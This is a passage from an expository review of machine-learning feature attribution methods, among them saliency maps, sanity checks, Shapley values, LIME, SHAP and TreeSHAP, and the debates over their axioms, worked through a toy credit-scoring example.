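| DeepLIFT | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 35 | 60 |

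The methods whose attributions sum to 60 all divide the bonus evenly, but they don't always agree. If the lender caps the score at 50, DeepLIFT scales both attributions down by the same proportion, to 20.8 and 29.2. Integrated gradients stops adding credit once the score along the line reaches the cap, which gives 20.6 and 29.4. Both pairs sum to 50, while the gradient at the applicant is zero for both features.

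Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, highlights the parts of an image that count in favour of a class, but doesn't account for the whole class score. The later layers of an image network contain coarse grids, each showing where in the image a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to the grid's values, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals. If a grid that responds to fur has a weight of 2, a spot where its value is 3 contributes 6 to the total at that spot. Enlarging the result to the size of the photograph produces a blurred patch over the highlighted region.

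### The viewer's eye

A credit file has a few dozen named features, so a lender can list their scores in a table. The photographs in Zeiler and Fergus's experiments had 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, which is too many for a useful table, and a single pixel means little by itself. But the scores have the same arrangement as the pixels, so researchers can print them as colours to make a picture that readers understand quickly. Baehrens and colleagues had already done this with handwritten digits. Their pictures showed which strokes to add to a 2 and which to erase for the classifier to label it an 8.

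Viewers could judge a relevance map immediately, since they could recognize a dog, for example, and see where it was in the image. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined how the original papers justified the methods for producing these maps. They found that most of the experiments for relevance propagation were meant to show the visual quality of the maps, while the case for Grad-CAM rested on how well it located objects.

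By inspecting the maps, Bach and colleagues saw that blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, and that a cat detector responded to wood and plaster that resembled fur. They also tested the maps on a task where they knew roughly what the answer should be, training a classifier to distinguish image tiles containing polygons from tiles that were empty or contained only circles. The maps gave positive scores near polygons and weakly negative ones near circles, although the classifier was trained without the shapes' locations.

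When a map of an ordinary photograph looks wrong, however, a viewer can't tell whether the map or the model is at fault. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, an accurate map will look wrong because it highlights the sky. Viewers can also be misled by a map that only traces the outlines in the photograph, since it will look right for any network, even one that has learned nothing.

### Networks with random weights

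In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and measured how similar the new map was to the original at each step. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from normal training. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

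Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps changed little when the learned weights in the upper layers were replaced with random values. The method combines the gradient with Zeiler and Fergus's rule for rectifiers, so it blocks the signal at inactive units and wherever the signal is negative. Its maps were often the sharpest and most attractive, but Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures.

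The results for integrated gradients were less clear, because the outline of the object remained visible after the weights had been randomized. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that this happened because Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that get a score of zero for any network. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets zero, so a white digit on a black background leaves its shape in the map whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly reported that after correcting for both choices, the scores from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

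This is a good defence of the numbers but a weaker one of the pictures. A viewer who sees the outline of a digit may still take it as evidence that the network has learned to recognise the digit. Sundararajan and Taly themselves said more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of tasks had confounded the sanity checks. Two different models may respond to the same pixels if those pixels contain most of the information in the image. In experiments on simple tasks of their own design, they found that some of the apparent failures could come from the task rather than the method.

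Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. Maps with no useful information can score very well, since random noise also changes completely when the network does. And replacing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so units that were highly active before will probably still have a large effect on the output, and the maps should remain somewhat similar. Several of the researchers had helped invent relevance propagation and had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on which method they prefer.

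The replies weaken the case for using the tests to rank methods. They do less to defend guided backpropagation, because a map that barely depends on the upper layers can't explain a decision those layers helped make. Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it describes them correctly.

### Attribution for language models

Relevance methods designed for pixels carry over easily to the tokens of a language model, which are words or pieces of words. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied relevance propagation to text classifiers, giving each word a score for how much it counted for or against the decision. These scores can be shown by colouring the words in the text.

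Relevance maps are harder to use with a model that generates long answers, because it generates one token at a time and each token has its own map. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 300, attributing each answer token to the prompt alone gives 600,000 numbers. Unlike a photograph, the answer also has no fixed layout, so there is no obvious way to combine the maps into one picture.

Researchers also attribute a model's output to its training examples, which is called data attribution, and to internal parts such as individual units or layers, which is called component attribution. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these and feature attribution are versions of the same problem, and that separate research communities have solved it with the same techniques under different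 names.

Removal is one of the shared techniques. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of an image. To score a training example in the same way, a researcher leaves it out, retrains the model and records how the output changes. For internal parts, a common procedure is causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. Run the model normally and save the activity of its internal parts.
2. Run it again with noise added to the input, so that it no longer gives its original answer.
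3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one part to its saved activity, and measure how much of the original answer returns.

Gradients provide an approximation that takes less computation. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a part's activity between the normal and noisy runs by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. The formula is close to that of integrated gradients but uses one slope instead of an average, so it can fail when that slope is zero. Gradient methods can also attribute outputs to training examples, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that scaled these methods to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

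The older problems carry over along with the techniques. If a training set contains two copies of a document, leaving out either one may change almost nothing, just as retraining without one of two correlated features may change almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues write that all three kinds of attribution require heavy computation, give results that vary from run to run, and lack an agreed way to tell a good score from a bad one. They cite the tests by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence of the last problem.

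Zhang and colleagues also consider the view that the three fields have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. They reply that researchers can borrow methods across fields, for instance by applying game-theoretic measures, which so far exist only for features, to training data or internal parts. This would plausibly help people who invent methods, but it matters less to a user, who still has to decide whether to fix a bad answer by changing the prompt, the training data or the model's internal parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that feature attribution might show no sign that a model uses a sensitive feature, while component attribution finds units that encode a bias.

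It is unclear whether input attribution is still a main tool for language models. Zhang and colleagues' table of representative methods suggests that new work has shifted toward internal components. None of its 19 methods for features dates from after 2022, while five of its 12 methods for internal components date from 2023 or 2024. But older methods may still be widely used, and the British survey from the first section doesn't show which methods firms applied to language models. Zhang and colleagues still recommend feature attribution for finding misleading patterns in a model's input and for checking compliance with regulation, but they give component attribution the central role in research into how language models work.

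## From game theory to the attribution of single predictions

Most relevance methods need access to a neural network's internals, but a bank may have only a scoring program that takes in a file and returns a number. Between 2009 and 2017, researchers in Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Seattle found ways to divide a single prediction of any such program among its input features, mostly by using a rule from game theory.

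### Shapley's rule

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. He was studying games in which players can team up. Each possible team, or coalition, S earns a known amount v(S), and an empty coalition earns nothing. Shapley asked how much each player's participation is worth if all n players work together.

Shapley's answer was the averaging over orders that statisticians later applied to R². A player's value is the average amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins:

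value of player i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The last bracket is what i adds to S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Both descriptions concern what a player can expect before the game, whereas attribution methods use the same arithmetic to divide up a result that has already occurred.

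To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. The toy lender's score is f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a records whether the applicant has a steady job and b whether they have a home. An applicant with both scores 60, and the analyst averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The analyst can measure earnings relative to the score of an applicant with neither, which is 0, or relative to the mean score, which is 22.5. With the mean as the baseline, the analyst averages over the possible values of any unknown feature, so knowing only about the job gives 35 and knowing only about the home gives 40.

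| Order | Job, from empty file | Home, from empty file | Job, from mean | Home, from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job first | 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Home first | 40 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Average | 25 | 35 | 16.25 | 21.25 |

The first pair of averages sums to 60 and the second to 37.5, which is 60 − 22.5. Changing the baseline matters more for an applicant with a job but no home, who scores 10. The job gets 10 and the lack of a home gets 0 when measured from the empty file, but they get 8.75 and −21.25 when measured from the mean. If the bank refuses this applicant, the main reason is the lack of a home, which only the second explanation shows.

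### Explanations for doctors

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, at the University of Ljubljana, noted with concern in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) that medical practitioners were reluctant to use machine learning models that often performed better than they did. An exception was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, so its predictions split into one contribution per feature. For a woman travelling third class on the Titanic, for instance, a naive Bayes model raised the chance of survival from 32% to 67%. Her sex counted in her favour, while her class and, slightly, her being an adult counted against her.

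They wanted the same display for every classifier, so that a hospital could replace its model without teaching its staff a new kind of explanation. The choice to give each feature one number therefore predated the use of game theory and came from a simple model whose structure made such numbers obvious.

In 2008, Igor Kononenko and Marko Robnik-Šikonja proposed a general method for explaining single predictions that masked one feature at a time. It failed when either of two features was enough to produce the prediction. Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, masking either one leaves the output unchanged, so the method gives both a contribution of zero. In 2009, they and Erik Štrumbelj instead masked every possible subset of features, which required retraining the classifier for each subset.

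The 2010 method avoids retraining by averaging the prediction over all values of the missing features, treating each value as equally likely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first defined a feature's contribution as its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. When the lender's file goes from empty to full, the job's contribution is 10 + 30/2 = 25. They then proved that this contribution is always the Shapley value. In the example with two inputs, the probability that the output is 1 is 3/4 when neither input is known, and each input gets half of the remaining 1/4.

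The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so they estimated the values by sampling. The contribution of feature i to an applicant's score takes five steps:

1. Put the features in a random order and pick a random comparison case.
2. Build a file with the applicant's values for i and everything before it in the order, and the comparison case's values for the rest.
3. Build a second file that differs only in taking i from the comparison case as well.
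4. Subtract the second file's prediction from the first's.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

The files mix two people's records, so this is marginal removal and can create applicants who don't exist. Usefully, the size of the sampling error is predictable. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature would put 99% of contributions to a probability within 0.01 of their true values. In practice, about a thousand gave a reasonably low error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but explaining one model with 279 features took over an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko doubted that anyone could understand an explanation with so many features.

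They also applied the method to models that had learned badly. One classifier had found patterns in random data, and the contributions showed those patterns. They considered this a success because the method was meant to reveal what a model had learned, correct or not. In another example, a random forest predicted that a patient's breast cancer would not recur, and the explanation showed that this was mainly because few of her lymph nodes had tested positive. They reported that oncologists found such explanations very useful, but they ran no user study.

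The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values for single predictions. In a further article in 2014, they drew values for the missing features from the training data.

### Transparency reports

Anupam Datta worked on privacy and accountability at Carnegie Mellon University. He and two colleagues had run experiments to find out how users' privacy settings affected the web ads they saw. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) proposed that organisations issue "transparency reports" on decisions made with personal data. Someone refused credit could use a report to find an error in their file or a way to reverse the decision, and a regulator could use one to look for discrimination. A May news item, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making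 accountable* (2016), introduced the work with the question of whether age, gender or education had most influenced a decision.

They imagined a removal company that hires with the help of a classifier. Men tend to be able to lift heavier weights, so hiring is correlated with both gender and lifting ability. To find out which one the classifier uses, an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value. As in permutation importance, this breaks the link between that feature and the others. The number of women hired does not rise, but it does when the analyst randomises their lifting ability instead. The distinction matters because the company may have a legal defence for selecting on strength that it would not have for selecting on gender.

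Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict income from US census data and tested it on 19,537 people. For more than half of them, replacing any one feature had no effect on the result. The researchers therefore replaced sets of features and used Shapley's rule to average how much influence each feature added to the sets.

They took the rule from research on voting power, where a coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 otherwise. A large state such as California has more votes in a US presidential election than Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania is more likely to decide the result. They called the Shapley value one of many reasonable measures, along with the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition the same weight instead of averaging over orders. The group had already applied game theory to classification in 2015, when *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*,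 by Datta, Datta and colleagues, derived a measure of influence for data labelled by an unknown classifier.

One of their sample reports concerned "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam. The classifier predicted that he had a low income even though he had capital gains of $14,344, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The report gave the most weight to his marital status, relationship and education, although he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country was to blame. In a second example, a classifier predicted that a man had a history of arrests although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His race, year of birth and gender contributed most to the prediction.

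A report can also leak information about the other people in the data. Datta and colleagues protected them by adding random noise, which barely affected most results. But the noise mattered more when they measured what caused differences between groups. Protecting a racial category with only 271 people took enough noise to make the result useless about 13% of the time, so an auditor would learn least about the smallest minorities.

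### A straight line near one case

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, at the University of Washington, started from trust rather than fair division. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a surrogate model to the predictions around one case. Hoffman had fitted a single regression to a clinician's judgments of many patients, whereas LIME fits a new one for each case, on the assumption that even a complicated function is nearly straight over a short distance.

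To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain class, LIME works as follows:

1. Describe the document by the words it contains, each of which can be present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random sets of words.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original: weight = exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
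5. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from their presence.

LIME uses the regression's coefficients as the explanation. For photographs, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

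Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately limited the number of words in an explanation, objecting that earlier methods, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, did not explicitly account for how much a reader can absorb. To check that the short lists described the model, they applied LIME to classifiers that used at most ten words per document. On average, LIME found over 90% of those words. A model with thousands of active features would be a harder test.

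The lender's applicant has only four possible files, with scores of 0, 10, 20 and 60. If all four get equal weight, the best-fitting surrogate is

score ≈ −7.5 + 25a + 35b

The surrogate's slopes equal the Shapley values measured from the empty file, but it predicts 52.5 for the applicant instead of 60. A straight-line formula cannot reproduce the bonus for having both a job and a home, so the surrogate is off by 7.5 on each of the four files.

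LIME would give more weight to files that resemble the applicant's. In the next table, the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, a file with one fact missing has a weight of w, and the empty file has a weight of w².

| w | Job | Home | Intercept | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | −7.5 | 52.5 |
| 1/3 | 32.5 | 42.5 | −16.9 | 58.1 |
| Near 0 | 40 | 50 | −30 | 60 |

As the weights concentrate on the applicant's file, the prediction improves, but the slopes move towards 40 and 50, the drops in score from removing each fact in turn. The user's choice of σ therefore determines how much of the bonus each feature gets. The last row shows how much the score would fall if the applicant lost the job, and the first is closer to a division of the score, so neither end of the range is wrong.

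A LIME explanation can also change between runs, because it depends on which altered copies the program happens to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the weights make the method "fairly robust to sampling noise." *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and shows that fitting LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Sampling can change the slopes considerably, as the lender's four files show. If the program draws only three of them, the surrogate fits all three exactly, but its slopes depend on which file is missing. Without the empty file, the slopes are 40 for the job and 50 for the home. Without the file with only a job, they are 40 and 20, and without the file with only a home, they are 10 and 50. In practice a program would include all four files, but with 30 features there are over a billion possible files, and 5,000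 copies cover about one in 215,000. Drawing more copies reduces this variation but does not settle the choice of σ.

### How SHAP joined the two lines

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also at the University of Washington, noticed that LIME and the game-theoretic methods both explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number for each feature present. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the results "expectation Shapley values". Their 2017 paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended the work and renamed the method SHAP.

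If a file has k of M features present, its weight must be

weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. For the empty file and the full file, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore be exactly right on those two files. For the lender, this fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the two slopes sum to 60. The two remaining files have equal weights, so the regression minimises

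(10 − job)² + (20 − home)², with job + home = 60

The solution is 25 for the job and 35 for the home. LIME with equal weights had found the same slopes, but its intercept of −7.5 left the explanation short of the score. The new weights make the explanation add up to the score by allowing larger errors for applicants with only a job or only a home. The surrogate gives the first 25 instead of 10 and the second 35 instead of 20, so each error is 15, twice as large as before.

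With more than two features, the slopes change too. Equal weights then give the Banzhaf index, which generally differs from the Shapley value. With ten features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives a file with one feature present, or one missing, 70 times the weight of a file with five. A nearly empty file therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives more weight to files closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression but gave up its emphasis on the immediate neighbourhood and, by removing the limit on the number of features, its emphasis on short explanations.

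One gain for the two lines of work was computational. Lundberg and Lee estimated Shapley values for two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. Their regression method, Kernel SHAP, reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders. In the 2016 version of this experiment, switching to LIME's weights reversed the sign of some features' effects. While preparing the 2017 paper, they discovered that economists had published an equivalent formula for Shapley values in 1988.

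They also argued that Shapley's rule is the only one that meets three reasonable requirements, a claim the next section examines. If they are right, LIME's choice of weights is a mistake, unless LIME is meant to answer a different question, about how small changes to one case affect the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional removal to represent missing features. To make it practical to compute, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. The features in real loan files are correlated, so the two methods can give different results.

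### Who cited whom

The reference lists show that the groups knew only some of one another's work.

| Publication | Cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko | Cites Datta, Sen and Zick | Cites relative importance in regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) | Their own 2009 article | – | No |
| Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) | No | – | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) | Yes | No | No |
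| Lundberg and Lee (2016) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lundberg and Lee (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko cited Shapley and researchers who had used his value to find out what the parts of a neural network do. Datta and colleagues cited some of the same research and compared their random replacement of features to Breiman's permutation importance. They did not cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and seem to have applied the Shapley value to predictions without knowing that the two already had. The missing citations don't prove this, but Lundberg and Lee also concluded that Datta and colleagues had proposed their sampling method independently, and found it nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's.

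Only Lundberg and Lee drew on the regression literature, and only through Lipovetsky and Conklin's 2001 article. They cited neither Kruskal nor the 1980 textbook that introduced averaging over orders. Lipovetsky and Conklin had divided R², which describes all the cases together, but Lundberg and Lee presented the method as dividing a single prediction. This made an old measure of global importance look like a forerunner of local attribution.

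The Seattle researchers were also in personal contact. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues thanked Lundberg for discussions, and the following year Lundberg and Lee thanked Ribeiro, along with Štrumbelj, Zick and Avanti Shrikumar, one of the inventors of DeepLIFT. By then, Lundberg and Lee presented LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and three Shapley methods as members of one class.

### Exact values for trees

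Kernel SHAP still relied on sampling when a model had many features. In 2018, Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests and Friedman's boosted trees.

TreeSHAP uses the fact that a tree can make a prediction when some features are unknown. A case follows its usual branch at a split on a known feature, but goes down both branches if the feature is unknown, and TreeSHAP averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Suppose the lender's tree splits first on the home and then on the job. If only the job is known, the home owners' branch and the other branch each get half the weight, and the prediction is (60 + 10)/2 = 35.

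Doing this separately for every subset of 30 features would take over a billion passes through each tree. TreeSHAP follows all the subsets down the tree together, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch. The work per leaf then grows roughly with the square of the tree's depth, which is 36 for a tree six levels deep. Shapley values are additive, so for a model that sums many trees, the program can add up the values from each tree.

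An earlier, faster method followed a case down the tree and credited each feature with the change in the average score at its splits. For the applicant with a job and a home, if the tree splits on the home first, the average goes from 22.5 to 40 and then to 60, so the home gets 17.5 and the job 20. If the tree splits on the job first, the job gets 12.5 and the home 25, although both trees make identical predictions. TreeSHAP gives the job 16.25 and the home 21.25 for both trees.

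Fast exact values mattered because tree ensembles were commonly used for tabular data such as credit files and medical records. Repeated runs on the same case now gave the same explanation, which sampling could not guarantee. The speed also made it practical to explain every case in a large dataset and summarise the results, for instance by averaging the absolute values of each feature's contributions to get a global importance score.

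In 2016, Lundberg and Lee had already explained many of a model's predictions at once. The model used 2,000 boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000. They drew each person's contributions as a column of coloured bars and placed the columns side by side. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, which suggested to them that many people had reported a couple's joint income. Datta and colleagues had also ranked it first, using a different measure on the same census data. This agreement makes it likely that marital status was influential in such models, but the guess about joint incomes came from knowing what the data meant.

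Only the calculation is exact, and the values describe the tree rather than the borrowers. Averaging over branches is one way to simulate missing features, and a later version of TreeSHAP can use a chosen set of comparison cases instead.

### Testing explanations on people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies to test whether LIME helped people. Two used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but partly by relying on irrelevant words. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. After the researchers removed many such words, a second classifier scored only 88.6% on held-out posts. But on a new collection of 819 web pages per class, it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the first.

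In the first study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of up to six words for each of six documents. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method that removed influential words until the prediction changed, and documents picked at random with documents chosen to cover many important words. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. Workers did best with LIME and chosen documents, but they were good at finding the better classifier in all four. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

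The second study tested whether such workers could improve the worse classifier. Ten of them each saw explanations for ten documents and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it for each worker, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more, which produced 10, then 50, then 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. This is the strongest of the three studies because people used the explanations to change a model and the researchers checked the result on separate data.

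The third study involved 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
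| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs twice. The fault was also easy to recognise once a patch of snow was highlighted. A classifier that misused a feature less visibly might have been harder to catch.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP's numbers matched the way people assign credit. They told 30 Mechanical Turk workers about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for one with neither. The workers then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. A second group of 52 divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Together, the men had won a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. In both cases, the most common answer agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other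 methods tested.

For the patient with both symptoms, Shapley's rule gives 1 to the fever and 1 to the cough, as does every rule that treats the symptoms alike and makes the contributions sum to 2. People had been asked to divide the score, so the task favoured methods that do so. If a doctor wanted to know what would happen without the fever, the answer would be that the score rises from 2 to 5. A contribution of −3 for the fever would describe this better than +1, and LIME also gives the fever a negative contribution when its weights are concentrated closely enough on the patient.

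The prize money was a better test, because people could have divided $5 among the three men in several plausible ways. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing, but giving all $5 to the best player would also have been defensible, since his answers alone were enough to win it. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods only with the most common answer, which doesn't show how many of the 52 people gave it. Neither group had to use an explanation to choose or repair a model, unlike the workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' studies.

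## Whether axioms single out one method

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with user tests, but their main argument was mathematical. The inventors of integrated gradients had argued along similar lines:

1. A good attribution satisfies certain conditions, or axioms.
2. Only one method satisfies all of them.
3. That method is therefore the right one.

The axiomatic case for using a single attribution method holds if the axioms suit every purpose and the proofs rule out every other method. Critics have questioned both premises.

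### The axioms

Shapley's proof uses four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values sum to what they earn together. For predictions, this is additivity of attributions.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

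The toy lender's score, f = 10a + 20b + 30ab (a for the job, b for the home), shows why these axioms allow only one answer. We can treat each term as a separate game. The home adds nothing to 10a, so the job gets all 10 points. Likewise, the home gets all 20 from 20b. In 30ab, neither feature adds anything alone, so by symmetry each gets 15. By linearity, we add these shares, which gives the job 25 and the home 35. Every game splits into terms like these, so the axioms determine every value.

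In 1985 H. P. Young replaced linearity with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's value must be at least as high in the first game. For example, if a lender starts rewarding steady jobs more for every kind of applicant, the attribution to having a steady job should not fall.

Lundberg and Lee adopted Young's condition under the name "consistency". They combined it with additivity and "missingness", which gives zero to an absent feature, and claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, disproved this with a rule that always adds the features in the same order. If the job always comes first, the rule gives the lender's applicant 10 for the job and 50 for the home. It satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but isn't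 the Shapley value. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back as a condition, so the mistake matters little for SHAP.

The problem is worse for Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks that applies Shapley's rule one layer at a time. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, a network that first multiplies x₁ by x₂ gives each of them a quarter of the credit and x₃ half. A network that first multiplies x₂ by x₃ gives half to x₁ instead. Both networks compute the same function, and its Shapley value is a third for each feature.

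*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) summarises a separate uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients. The theorem's axioms include completeness (also called additivity), zero credit for unused features, linearity, and equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Any method that satisfies the axioms must add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also treats symmetric features alike.

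The restriction to a single path matters because Shapley values average over several paths and satisfy the same axioms. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for the lender but not in general. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

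Adding an axiom can single out either method. Proportionality requires that if a function depends only on the sum of its features, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. This selects integrated gradients, whose attributions here are in the ratio 5 to 1. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its attribution. This selects the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Both axioms sound reasonable, so the choice of method depends on which axiom one prefers.

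### Whether the numbers should sum

Shapley's players divide something like money, so their shares have to sum to the amount available, but a prediction does not have to be divided. The lender's applicant gets attributions of 25 for the job and 35 for the home, although losing the job would lower the prediction by 40 points and losing the home would lower it by 50. Someone worried about losing a job needs the 40, but additivity rules out attributions of 40 and 50 because the two must sum to 60.

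Sundararajan and Najmi treat additivity as part of the definition of the problem, because anyone who wants to divide a difference among the features needs numbers that sum to it. They are right about what such a division requires, but this doesn't show that users want one.

A lender could instead report 10 points for the job, 20 for the home and 30 for having both. These numbers sum to 60 without splitting the bonus arbitrarily. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes a related approach by scoring groups of features. It proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions. The drawback is the number of possible groups, which is already 1,023 for ten features.

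Linearity is also open to doubt. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) quotes game theorists who called some of Shapley's axioms "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". The usual worry about linearity is that players may not play a combined game as they would play its parts. If two firms merge, a worker's bargaining position in the new firm need not be the sum of the worker's positions in the old ones.

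Machine learning offers a better reason for linearity. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so Sundararajan and Najmi expect its attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions. But a lender may turn the score into a decision. Suppose it approves anyone who scores at least 50, and an applicant needs both a job and a home to reach 50. With the empty file as the baseline, each feature gets half the credit for the approval, although the home gets more credit for the score. Both answers satisfy Shapley's axioms, so someone still has to choose whether to explain the score or the decision.

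In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep linearity but drop the other axioms of integrated gradients as too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies linearity, completeness and zero credit for unused features, its attributions for a smooth model must be close to the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. The gap can be large only if the model is strongly curved. They suggest that known faults of this formula, such as its tendency to trace edges in images, may therefore carry over to any method that satisfies these axioms.

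Their alternative starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose attributions for these functions and build other models as sums of the functions. One choice gives each feature the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. If a and b range from 0 to 1, the lender's applicant gets 35 for the job and 40 for the home. But for a model that scores applicants as 60a, the home gets 30, even though the model doesn't use it.

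Janssen and colleagues propose different axioms for scientists who want to learn about data. One requires that adding a copy of a feature not change the importance of the existing features. Shapley's division of explained variance breaks this rule. If the half of applicants who have a job score 60 and the rest score 0, having a job explains a variance of 900. Adding an exact copy of the job column cuts the original column's share to 450.

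### One rule, many games

Sundararajan and Najmi mainly object to the uniqueness claim. Shapley's axioms determine the attributions only after someone has defined the value of each coalition of features. For a prediction, this means choosing a baseline and a rule for removing features, and different choices define different games.

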